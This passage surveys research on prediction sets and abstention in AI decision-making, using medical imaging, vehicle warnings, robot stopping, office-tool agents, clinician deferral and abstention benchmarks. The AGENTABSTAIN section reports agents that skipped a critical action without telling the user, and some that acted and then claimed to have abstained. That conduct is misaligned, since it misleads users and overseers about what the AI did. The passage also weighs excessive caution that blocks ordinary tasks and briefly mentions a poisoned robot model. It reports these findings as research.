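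The rule can also be too cautious. With a weak predictor, calibration might put every label with a probability of at least 0.01 in the prediction set. The set would then include a severe condition with a probability of 0.02, and the agent would take a precaution with a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, observe that the max-min rule has "no incentive to hedge" against labels outside the set. They derive the largest expected loss that an action can have if the truth lies outside the set with probability at most $\alpha$:

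$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\max\{\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a),\ 0\}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the action's worst losses inside and outside the set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, doing nothing scores 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the precaution scores 5, so the agent takes the precaution. But the formula uses $\alpha$ in place of the predicted probability. If the severe condition had a probability of only 0.001, the agent would still take the precaution, although doing nothing would have an expected loss of 0.1. The derivation also assumes coverage holds for each individual case, while conformal methods guarantee it only on average.

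### X-rays, skin lesions and retinas

To test how much this matters with real predictors, Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, compared the Bayes action with a range of set methods on three collections of medical images. For each collection, they trained a ConvNeXt V2-Tiny classifier, froze it, and gave every method the same probabilities. They repeated the calibration with ten random splits of the calibration data, always testing on the same images.

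The first collection has chest X-rays from a COVID-19 database, with 4,234 test images. Li and Yu count the three abnormal labels as severe and "no action" as the harmful response to them. A respiratory physician set the loss of each action, which depends on the true condition:

| Action | If lungs are normal | If viral pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
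| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| More testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With these losses, the max-min rule amounts to an abstention rule. If the set holds one label, the agent takes the action that suits that label. If it holds two or more, whichever they are, the agent abstains and falls back on more testing. Wang and Dobriban's formula with $\alpha = 0.05$ gives the same actions.

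Among the set methods, RAC and ROCP design their sets around the losses. The others ignore the losses when they build sets. LAS uses the score from the hospital example, one minus the label's probability. APS adds up probabilities from the most probable label downwards, RAPS and SAPS are variants of it, and Mondrian APS calibrates each class separately. These are the averages over the ten splits, where the severe-case miss rate is what Li and Yu call severe-action error:

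| Method | Set coverage | Labels per set | Severe-case miss rate | Modelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | 95.3% | 1.02 | 5.10% | 0.389 |
| APS | 95.3% | 1.01 | 5.01% | 0.387 |
| LAS | 95.1% | 1.01 | 4.86% | 0.388 |
| ROCP (exact version) | 95.2% | 1.02 | 4.68% | 0.391 |
| Bayes action | no set | no set | 4.46% | 0.391 |
| ROCP (its designers' code) | 95.2% | 1.02 | 4.45% | 0.391 |
| Mondrian APS | 96.3% | 1.04 | 3.03% | 0.445 |
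| RAPS | 94.3% | 1.09 | 2.69% | 0.749 |
| SAPS | 95.8% | 1.51 | 0.56% | 1.527 |

The top four methods all had valid sets, yet they left more severe cases without treatment than the Bayes action did. The gaps are small, about two to six extra patients per 1,000 severe cases. The four methods' miss rates had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points across the splits, and Li and Yu ran significance tests only against their own method, not against the Bayes action. Their method penalises harmful actions directly and then tests whether the data support a claim of safety. It cut the miss rate to 0.54 per cent, with a modelled loss of 1.181.

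In modelled loss, which also counts needless treatment and testing, the top four matched the Bayes action or did very slightly better. No rule could beat the Bayes action on average if the probabilities were exact, so its tiny deficit may be due to chance or to inexact probabilities. Li and Yu trained the classifier with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, and with extra weight on rare classes.

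The losses also explain why the gaps are so small. If a patient has either normal lungs or one particular condition of the three, the Bayes action switches away from "no action" once that condition's probability reaches 40 to 44 per cent, depending on the condition. Plain prediction switches at 50 per cent, and a method whose sets nearly all hold one label acts almost the same way. The Bayes action and plain prediction therefore differ only for patients in the narrow range between those thresholds. In the invented example the precaution was worthwhile from 5 per cent, so the range was much wider.

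On skin lesions, most set methods missed fewer severe cases than the Bayes action. Severe cases are melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, and missing one means choosing the harmful action, routine follow-up. The Bayes action missed 3.22 per cent of severe cases and RAC missed 3.44 per cent, but exact ROCP missed only 1.84 per cent, LAS 0.57, APS 0.34 and Mondrian APS zero.

These methods avoided severe errors by being cautious with almost everyone. Their sets contained, on average, between four and six of the eight possible diagnoses. For any set that includes both melanoma and an ordinary mole, the max-min rule orders a biopsy, because its worst loss is 3, compared with 4 for a dermatology referral, 6 for the urgent pathway and 10 for routine follow-up. The Bayes action accepts some risk by design. If the only possible diagnoses are melanoma and an ordinary mole, it chooses routine follow-up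 when the probability of melanoma is below one in seven.

On the skin lesions, the set methods had modelled losses of 1.475 or more, compared with 1.137 for the Bayes action. A rule that always took a safe action missed no severe cases and had a loss of 1.249, which is lower than any set method's. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than ten points should raise its loss, which would make the Bayes action more cautious too.

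None of the methods made a severe error on the third collection, retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Their modelled losses ranged from 1.30 for RAPS to 2.03, with the Bayes action at 1.32.

All of these losses are expert judgements about hypothetical actions. Nobody treated a patient based on the results, and Li and Yu note that nobody has validated the losses as measures of clinical harm.

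### The case for sets: a floor under the outcome

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, who designed RAC, don't claim that sets minimise expected loss. They have in mind a cautious decision maker who wants a promise about each case. The promise is a number $\nu(x)$, a floor that the utility $u$ (loss with its sign reversed) should rarely fall below:

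$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The goal is to make the average floor as high as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only the sets and their coverage, and $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the max-min rule gives the best floor in the worst case. They also prove that a max-min rule over well-designed sets can do as well as any policy, even one based on the full probability distribution, so such sets contain all the information the agent needs for this goal.

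By that standard, doing nothing is the right choice for the patient with the 7 per cent risk. With $\alpha = 0.1$, doing nothing guarantees a loss of at most 0, because the loss is 0 in 93 per cent of cases, while the precaution guarantees only a loss of at most 5. The theorem is correct, but the floor does not depend on how bad the other 7 per cent of outcomes are. Doing nothing would remain the best choice by this standard even if an untreated severe case had a loss of a million points instead of 100. With $\alpha = 0.05$, doing nothing guarantees only a loss of at most 100, so the precaution is the better choice. A decision maker who fears a rare disaster therefore needs an $\alpha$ smaller than the disaster's probability.

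Sets also keep their guarantee when the probabilities are inaccurate, while the Bayes action, like Chow's rule, depends on them. Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with an agent that recalibrates its probabilities and takes the Bayes action. They used the same X-ray database and losses as Li and Yu later did, but an older classifier, Inception-v3. The Bayes agent took no action for more than 60 per cent of COVID-19 patients. RAC with $\alpha = 0.02$ took no action for fewer than 10 per cent, and its average utility was less than 5 per cent below the Bayes agent's.

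This looks like the opposite of Li and Yu's result, but the predictors were probably very different. With these losses, the Bayes agent takes no action only if its forecast probability of normal lungs is above 54 per cent. Its recalibrated forecasts must therefore have given most of the COVID-19 patients a better than even chance of being healthy.

RAC's sets were also much larger in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), which used the same database and type of classifier with $\alpha = 0.05$. They held 3.25 of the four labels on average, so at least three quarters of the patients must have had a set with two or more labels. Under the losses above, the max-min rule sends all of these patients for more testing. In Li and Yu's experiment, the sets averaged 1.02 labels, so RAC rarely ordered tests out of uncertainty. RAC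 is safer with a weak predictor largely because it then abstains on most patients.

Wang and Dobriban raised the stakes by multiplying the losses from untreated or wrongly treated disease by ten. RAC's average loss then rose sharply as $\alpha$ grew. ROCP, which they designed, stayed stable, almost eliminated the worst mistakes and nearly matched the average loss of the recalibrated Bayes agent.

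ROCP achieved this partly by ordering more testing whatever the X-ray showed. For a patient whose set holds only "normal", the formula gives "no action" a score of $100\alpha$ and more testing a score of 6. At any $\alpha$ above 0.06, ROCP therefore tests even these patients, and the same calculation leads to testing for every other possible set. Testing everyone may well be sensible when an untreated case is so harmful, but a clinic could do that without a predictor or a calibration set.

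### Coverage for the action the agent takes

Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee is an average over all patients, so one action can be much less safe than the others. Suppose an agent takes a precaution for 800 of 1,000 patients, and their sets all contain the true condition. It does nothing for the other 200, and 90 of those have a severe condition that their set omits. Set coverage is 91 per cent, which meets a 90 per cent target, but doing nothing is wrong 45 per cent of the time.

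Zhu and colleagues call such averages "dangerously misleading" and require the promise to hold separately for each action:

$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X) \mid a(X) = a\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This is hard to calibrate because changing the sets also changes which patients receive which action. On the X-rays, the method was the only one tested that kept every action within its 5 per cent limit. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, though its guaranteed floor was slightly lower. It chose quarantine for 2.7 per cent of patients, while the other methods never chose it.

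The stricter promise does not fix the problem in the original example. If the agent does nothing for 1,000 patients who each have a 7 per cent risk, the promise fails for about 70 of them, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows 100 failures. Conditioning on the action prevents low failure rates for safe actions from offsetting a high rate for a dangerous one, but it still ignores how much harm each failure does.

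So far the action has not affected the diagnosis, but the outcome of a treatment depends on what the agent does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that ordinary coverage is then not enough. Suppose an agent has one prediction set for the outcome under drug A and another for the outcome under drug B. Each set is valid for 90 per cent of patients and too optimistic for the other 10 per cent, and the two sets fail for different patients. An agent that always picks the drug with the better-looking set will pick the wrongly optimistic one whenever there is one, so the sets it acts on fail for 20 per cent of patients. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome that follows from the chosen action, and give a calibration method that achieves it.

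### When a person has to use the set

An agent can follow the max-min rule exactly, but a doctor shown a prediction set has to decide how to use it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. For someone who has only calibrated probabilities and wants to minimize expected loss, the best choice is the Bayes action. A set doesn't show which of its labels are more probable, so there are several reasonable ways to use it, and they can lead to different actions.

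Hullman and colleagues give an example with three conditions, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The prediction set is {B, C}, with 95 per cent coverage. Suppose, in addition, that A has a loss of 100 if nobody takes a precaution against it, and that the precaution has a loss of 4:

| How the doctor uses the set | Probability given to A | Precaution against A? |
|---|---|---|
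| Splits 95 per cent between B and C according to their priors and leaves 5 per cent for A | 5% | Yes, because 5 is more than 4 |
| Treats B and C as equally likely and rules out A | 0% | No |
| Prepares for the worst condition in the set | Ignores A | No |

The first doctor makes the safer choice, but the reason is doubtful because the true condition may lie outside the set {B, C} much more or much less often than 5 per cent of the time. To correct for that, the doctor would need to know how often each condition occurs among patients given that set. Someone who fully understood the relation between the scans and the conditions would not need the set.

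Doctors may also have information that isn't in the model's input, such as how the patient looks and what symptoms they describe. Neither a calibrated probability nor a coverage guarantee accounts for that information. Full calibration is also difficult in practice, because the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of classes.

Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid prediction sets. People may misuse probabilities too, and preparing for the worst condition in the set may suit medicine. A set can also remind a doctor of a diagnosis they would not otherwise have considered.

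The limited evidence on how people use prediction sets is mixed. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman described an experiment in which people labelled images after seeing a model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a 95 per cent prediction set. On images like those in the model's training data, the sets offered little advantage and reduced accuracy for some types of image. On altered images, people with sets were slightly more accurate than those with either other display, even though the sets for the hardest of these images contained about 61 labels on average.

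## What happens after the agent abstains: inaction, automatic fallbacks and human review

Asking a doctor to choose from a prediction set is one possible fallback. Abstaining helps only if the fallback does less harm than the agent's own prediction would have done. Evaluations often assume that the fallback is harmless, or that a person who takes over will do as well as usual. Experiments with cars, robots, software agents and clinicians have tested those assumptions. Most of the abstention rules in these experiments have no formal guarantee, but a guarantee wouldn't have changed the fallback.

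### Cars that wait for more evidence

Cars can warn one another by radio about accidents and flooded roads. A car that receives a warning must decide, before its driver can see the hazard, whether to take a detour, and some warnings may be deliberately false. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulates cars that can postpone this decision.

Each warning or all-clear gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher if the network rates the sender as trustworthy, the sender is close to the reported spot and the message is recent. A message with weight $w$ gives its claim support $w$ and assigns the remaining $1-w$ to "don't know". Any conflict between messages also goes to "don't know". The car decides once the support for "hazard" and the support for "no hazard" differ by at least 0.10, and otherwise checks again a second later.

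Suppose a car has received one hazard warning with a weight of 0.50 and one all-clear with a weight of 0.45. The support is 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 for a hazard and 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 against. The difference of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the car waits. If a third message with a weight of 0.50 confirms the hazard, the difference grows to 0.41. If it is another all-clear, the difference becomes 0.34 in the other direction. The baseline, a forced rule that combines messages in the same way but has no threshold, would already have chosen the detour after the first two messages.

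There isn't much time to wait. A car begins to decide 325 metres from the centre of the event and has to finish by 250 metres, where it would observe the event for itself. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three policies for cars that are still unsure at that point. The main comparison with the forced rule had 150 cars on a grid of streets, 14 kinds of attack, and 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the cars lying. With a control that had no liars, this makes 43 conditions, each with 20 runs:

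| What the car does | Hazards missed, per 1,000 encounters with a hazard | Needless detours, per 1,000 encounters without one |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once (forced rule) | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Waits, then keeps its route if still unsure | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Waits, then follows its best guess if still unsure | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Waits, then takes the detour if still unsure | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Cars that stayed unsure and did nothing missed 37 more hazards per 1,000 than cars that had to decide at once, but made 29 fewer needless detours. If encounters with and without a hazard are equally common, doing nothing lowers total harm only if a missed hazard is less than about 0.8 times as harmful as a needless detour. Driving into an accident is normally much worse than taking a longer route, so abstaining and doing nothing is less safe here than a forced decision.

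Waiting and then following the best guess produced fewer errors of both kinds than the forced rule in all 43 conditions. The differences between the policies show that an unsure car's best guess was still right about three times in four, and a car that kept its route because it was unsure made no use of that evidence. In about 52 of every 1,000 encounters with a hazard, the car was still unsure when its time ran out, and its best guess would have been right in 41 of them. Without a hazard, the best guess would have been right in 42 of 57.

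An error rate based on firm decisions would not reveal this. Wrong firm decisions made up 4.7 per cent of encounters in which a car had any messages, compared with 7.2 per cent for the forced rule. That figure is a joint risk, and it is the same for all three policies because they differ only in what unsure cars do. By joint risk, the cars that waited and did nothing look about a third safer than the forced ones, although they missed over a third more hazards. (The 0.10 threshold is a fixed setting with no guaranteed error rate.)

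Some designers of competing systems reject waiting because it delays decisions. In these simulations the delay was slight. Cars that could wait decided to detour 59 metres before the 250-metre line on average, compared with 60 metres for cars that could not wait. When cars could start deciding from 500 metres away, the figures were 168 metres for cars that could wait and 176 metres for those that could not, and waiting still gave fewer errors of both kinds.

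Waiting helps only if better evidence will arrive. A car approaching an accident keeps receiving messages, whereas an X-ray awaiting review stays the same. When traffic was twice as dense, the share of encounters that ended with an unsure car fell from 5.4 to 1.8 per cent, and doing nothing led to only 6 extra missed hazards per 1,000. The simulation assumed that every message within range arrives, and lost messages would leave more cars unsure. Later messages can also be false. When a quarter of the cars lied about hazards and also claimed to be right beside them, the system with waiting and best guesses missed 127 hazards per 1,000, compared with 116 for a competing system that ignores the sender's position.

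### Robots that stop with something in the gripper

A robot arm has to move in order to stop. Singh and colleagues' grocery robot can reject every movement that looks dangerous, but their tests did not show what the arm does next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured that next step in a related setting in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. Their robots stop because a task is prohibited rather than because of uncertainty, but in both cases the robot needs a safe way to handle whatever it is holding.

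The robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In simulation, the original model begins a task such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Once the gripper has closed on the object, a retrained model takes over, either early or halfway through the remaining movement. Liu and colleagues recorded how often the robot still finished the prohibited task and how often there was a physical incident, mainly a dropped object or another object falling. These are averages over three groups of tasks:

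| Model that takes over | Finishes the prohibited task | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no stop | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to get the task wrong | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| The same, plus practice on permitted tasks | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Two of the methods teach the model to get the prohibited task wrong without teaching it what to do instead. Both stopped most attempts but caused more incidents than letting the robot finish. In nearly every run, the arm received commands at its controller's limit. In the two task groups where Liu and colleagues tracked the object, it ended up 64 to 72 centimetres from its position at the takeover, compared with 3 centimetres when the robot was trained to hold still.

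Whether an untaught stop is better than none depends on how harmful the interrupted task would have been. With the third method in the table, there were 88 fewer completed prohibited tasks and about 15 more incidents per 100 takeovers. The stop therefore lowers total harm if completing the task is more than about 18 per cent as harmful as an incident. That is probably true of a prohibited task, but stopping is harder to justify when the robot is merely unsure. If only 10 of every 100 interrupted tasks would have ended in an error, and an error is no worse than a dropped bottle, the 15 extra incidents do more harm than the stops prevent.

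To teach the robot to hold still, Liu and colleagues took recordings of the prohibited task and replaced the arm command at every moment with "no movement". They left the gripper command unchanged, so a closed gripper stayed closed. They then trained the model on these altered recordings together with unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks. A robot trained without the altered recordings finished the prohibited task almost every time, and its incident rates on the two groups of tasks tested were 2.1 and 30.9 per cent, compared with zero for the full method. Because that robot hardly ever stopped, its results are little evidence of how dangerous an untaught stop would be. A robot trained without the permitted tasks held still in response to everything and completed no permitted task.

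Stopping partway is also harder to learn than not starting. Some retrained models never switched on a prohibited stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but switched it on in every run when they took over halfway. A test of abstention that always begins at the first step would not detect this failure.

The zero incident rate shows only that a robot can learn a safe stop where one exists, because Liu and colleagues limited the test to tasks in which a scripted hold had already prevented both completion and incidents. An unstable load may need a controlled movement, such as setting it down, which they leave to future research. Untaught stops weren't always bad. In a second test, the original model, which an attacker had poisoned, had incidents in 37.5 per cent of runs. Four methods that taught no alternative stopped every attack, with incident rates from zero to 40 per cent.

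### Software agents that act less often but no more safely

When a software agent abstains, often nothing happens, which should be the safest fallback. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, by Jiapeng Li (2026), tests this with 11 simulated office tools that read documents, close support tickets and give customers discounts. For each task, the agent either abstains or picks one complete tool call from those it has permission to make. An outcome is unsafe if, for example, the agent closes a ticket without a current approval. In the main noisy setting, the agent's information about approvals is wrong 15 per cent of the time.

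Two of the methods learn from a log of 6,000 earlier decisions. The direct method predicts each tool's chance of success and of an unsafe outcome. The doubly robust method corrects these predictions with the logged results, giving more weight to results from tools that the logging program rarely chose. Each method also has a cautious variant, which considers a tool only if the log contains at least five uses of it in the same kind of situation. The variant lowers a tool's score when the method's component models disagree, and it abstains if no score reaches a cut-off. Li set the cut-off with separate calibration data but describes the procedure as a heuristic, and it has no formal guarantee.

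| Method | Acts on | Succeeds, of all tasks | Unsafe, of all tasks | Unsafe, of tasks acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 73.1% | 57.8% | 0.50% | 0.68% |
| Direct, cautious | 43.9% | 37.8% | 0.62% | 1.41% |
| Doubly robust | 74.1% | 57.9% | 0.81% | 1.09% |
| Doubly robust, cautious | 43.1% | 37.6% | 0.88% | 2.04% |
| Always uses the complete or checked tool | 81.3% | 55.9% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

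The cautious variants acted on about 44 per cent of tasks instead of 73 per cent, but still had slightly more unsafe outcomes. In 10,000 test tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 50 to 62 for the direct method and from 81 to 88 for the doubly robust one. These differences could be due to chance, but both variants should have had far fewer unsafe outcomes, because they declined two fifths of the tasks that the methods had previously accepted.

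Abstaining alone can't have raised the count, because an abstention never has an unsafe outcome in this simulation. The variants must have chosen different tools on some of the tasks they still accepted. The requirement of five logged uses probably contributed. The program that produced the log picked the cheapest tool 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random, so cheap tools had the most logged uses. Some of the cheap tools close a ticket without checking the approval. In line with this, the average fee per successful task fell by about 30 per cent for the direct method and 40 per cent for the doubly robust one.

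The agent in the last row of the table takes a better precaution. For tickets and discounts, it always uses the tool that checks every approval or discount limit before changing anything. It acts on more tasks than any other agent and has no unsafe outcomes, because the simulated tool always catches the problem. Its average fee per success is about twice the direct method's. A real tool might have faults, but where a reliable check is available, running it is safer than guessing when to abstain.

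### Clinicians who know that the AI has deferred

Simulations of human review usually assume that people are as accurate on the cases the AI declines as they were when working alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. It gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases based on real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided whether to treat each condition, with antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively.

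Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, right or wrong. The other 134 saw only some of the predictions, and in place of the rest they saw the message "the model defers to you". They had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

Jabbour and colleagues chose the predictions to withhold by looking at the true diagnoses. The system withheld every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11 per cent of those withheld. No real confidence score, calibrated or not, would select so well. These are the clinicians' decisions on the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction:

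| | No AI | AI prediction shown, mostly wrong | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Compared with showing a wrong prediction, deferring was probably safer. It reduced needless treatment to the level without AI and left the rate of missed treatment about the same. But clinicians who received a deferral did not perform as they had without AI. They left 42 per cent of the conditions untreated instead of 31, and the increase was statistically significant. (The fall in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent was not.)

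A calculation that uses the clinicians' unaided error rate as the harm of the fallback would predict 31 missed treatments per 100 conditions, but the clinicians missed 42. Jabbour and colleagues add that undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them. A better selection rule wouldn't help much, since the rule in the study was already close to perfect.

Some clinicians may have treated less because they took the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the earlier explanation. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Experience with such tools may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, and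 the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

The study used an online survey, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also account for part of the decline. Even so, the study is a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy after a deferral instead of using the figure from their ordinary work.

### KnowNo: a guarantee that relies on the helper

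*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from robotics of a conformal guarantee with a person as the fallback. It presents KnowNo, a method for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Someone might ask the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the method adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". Split conformal prediction then narrows the options. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

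For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues prove that the robot completes at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new tasks, with a confidence over the draw of the calibration set that is 99 per cent in their experiments.

The proof assumes that the helper never makes a mistake. The person picks the right option whenever it is in the set and otherwise halts the robot, so a task can fail only if the set leaves out the right option. The robot must also perceive its surroundings correctly and carry out the chosen step successfully. If the robot asks for help in a share $H$ of tasks, and the helper makes a mistake in a share $e$ of those, the guarantee weakens to

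$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + He.$$

In the kitchen experiments, the target success rate was 85 per cent and the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. A helper who is wrong one time in ten would add up to 6.7 percentage points to the failure rate, so the guaranteed success rate would drop to about 78 per cent. Even with faithful help, the robot succeeded in 76 per cent of trials. Its plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but it sometimes failed to carry them out.

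When a robot sorted toy food on a table according to someone's preferences, it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. It completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it always acted on its best guess. A person therefore had to step in during 92 of every 100 trials for the robot to complete 36 more tasks. That much help is worthwhile if a wrong step could start a fire in the microwave, but less obviously so if the robot is sorting toy food.

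Calibration did reduce how often the robot needed help. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated method that adds options to the set until their stated probabilities reach a chosen total. When they tuned this method to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, it asked for help at 72 per cent of steps in the sorting task and in 81 per cent of kitchen trials. The guarantee also held with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, but only because the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of cases.

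Later research aimed to reduce the number of requests for help. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that its own method asked for unnecessary help much less often than KnowNo at every target success rate. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) splits a mission into small subtasks. When the robot is unsure about one, it first looks for another that would also advance the mission, and asks a person for help only if there is none. The paper reports a much lower help rate than an earlier conformal planner, apparently KnowNo, at the same success rate.

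*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots. With a small language model, its planner had a help rate of 8.9 per cent at a 90 per cent target and 15.6 per cent at a 95 per cent target. These tests took place in simulated homes, and the help rates aren't directly comparable with KnowNo's. The results suggest that a planner can keep the guarantee without constantly asking for help.

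### Agents that abstain too seldom

Tests of agents without a calibrated abstention rule suggest that they should abstain more often, even though the fallbacks described so far were often worse than they seemed. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 instructions about photographs of real scenes. The robot should have declined or asked a question every time because, for example, the instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, or asked for "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent.

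The models were worst at abstaining when an instruction fitted several objects, and usually picked one of the candidates instead. They abstained in 2.6 per cent of these cases on average, compared with 41.3 per cent when the object was missing. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less, perhaps because it helped them find a way round the obstacle.

Telling Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in the prompt that it may abstain, and showing it some examples, raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. We therefore can't tell good judgement from excessive caution in the main results. Also, not every failure to abstain is harmful. In one example, the robot is told to turn off a monitor that is already off, and going ahead may do no damage.

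Li found an even stronger tendency to act in two small Qwen2.5 models. In a separate test with public questions, neither model abstained on any of the 128 questions for which no available function was suitable. Li used a single fixed prompt and models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks for software agents. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which has a single change such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. Across 17 language models, the agents were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. The newest models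 tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current agents may do better.

The agents went ahead in 19.7 per cent of the runs in which they should have abstained. In another 17.8 per cent, they declined to take the critical action but did not tell the user. The most worrying group was the 2.6 per cent in which the agent took the action, or delivered the work, and then said it had abstained.

Several agents cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveller with no flight, whereas asking before cancelling would have kept the original booking. The harm of the fallback therefore depends on when the agent abstains. In tasks where the problem became apparent only partway through, 74 per cent of the failures to abstain occurred after the agent had seen evidence of the problem in a tool's output.

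Which agent is safer depends on how common such problems are. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7 per cent of the tasks it should carry out and 43.6 per cent of those it should decline. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tasks call for abstention and that the benchmark's rates carry over:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
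|---|---|---|
| Fails on tasks it should carry out | 79 | 223 |
| Fails to abstain properly | 28 | 11 |

Compared with the agent that abstains less, Claude Opus 4.7 would avoid about 18 failures to abstain but add about 144 failures on ordinary tasks. It does less total harm if a failure to abstain is, on average, more than about eight times as harmful as a failure on an ordinary task. That may well be true for transferring money, but the agent that abstains less is probably the better choice for drafting meeting notes.

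## When the conditions behind the guarantee fail

That comparison assumes the benchmark's rates carry over to everyday tasks. Formal guarantees depend on a similar assumption, exchangeability. A new scanner can break this assumption, and so can a winter when patients are sicker than those in the calibration set. It may also fail if the model begins to score the same cases differently, for example after someone rewords its instructions.

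Such changes are normal in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold of a robot fault alarm so that at most a chosen share of fault-free runs trigger the alarm. According to the paper, this guarantee doesn't strictly hold for robots in use, because surroundings and operators change, hardware wears out and sensors drift.

After such a change, the agent still abstains at the same threshold, but its error rate may be higher or lower than the target. The calibrated threshold then offers no more assurance than one set by hand.

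### Familiar cases in different proportions

In an invented example, an agent answers easy and hard questions. An engineer calibrates its threshold on an even mix to keep selective risk at or below 10 per cent. Later, three quarters of the questions are hard:

| Per 1,000 questions | Half hard | Three quarters hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions accepted (wrong) | 450 (18) | 225 (9) |
| Hard questions accepted (wrong) | 250 (50) | 375 (75) |
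| Selective risk | 68 of 700 (9.7%) | 84 of 600 (14.0%) |
| Abstentions | 300 | 400 |
| Errors under plain prediction | 200 | 270 |

The agent treats each kind of question as before, and still errs on 4 per cent of the easy questions it accepts and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Its selective risk now exceeds the limit because a larger share of its answers are to hard questions.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a milder change with three small language models and school science questions. They calibrated one threshold for each model on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10 per cent among the answered questions with 95 per cent confidence. For the test, they raised the share of hard questions to half. The error rate then exceeded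 10 per cent in 47 per cent of resampled trials for Qwen3-4B, 32 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 per cent for Gemma-3-4B.

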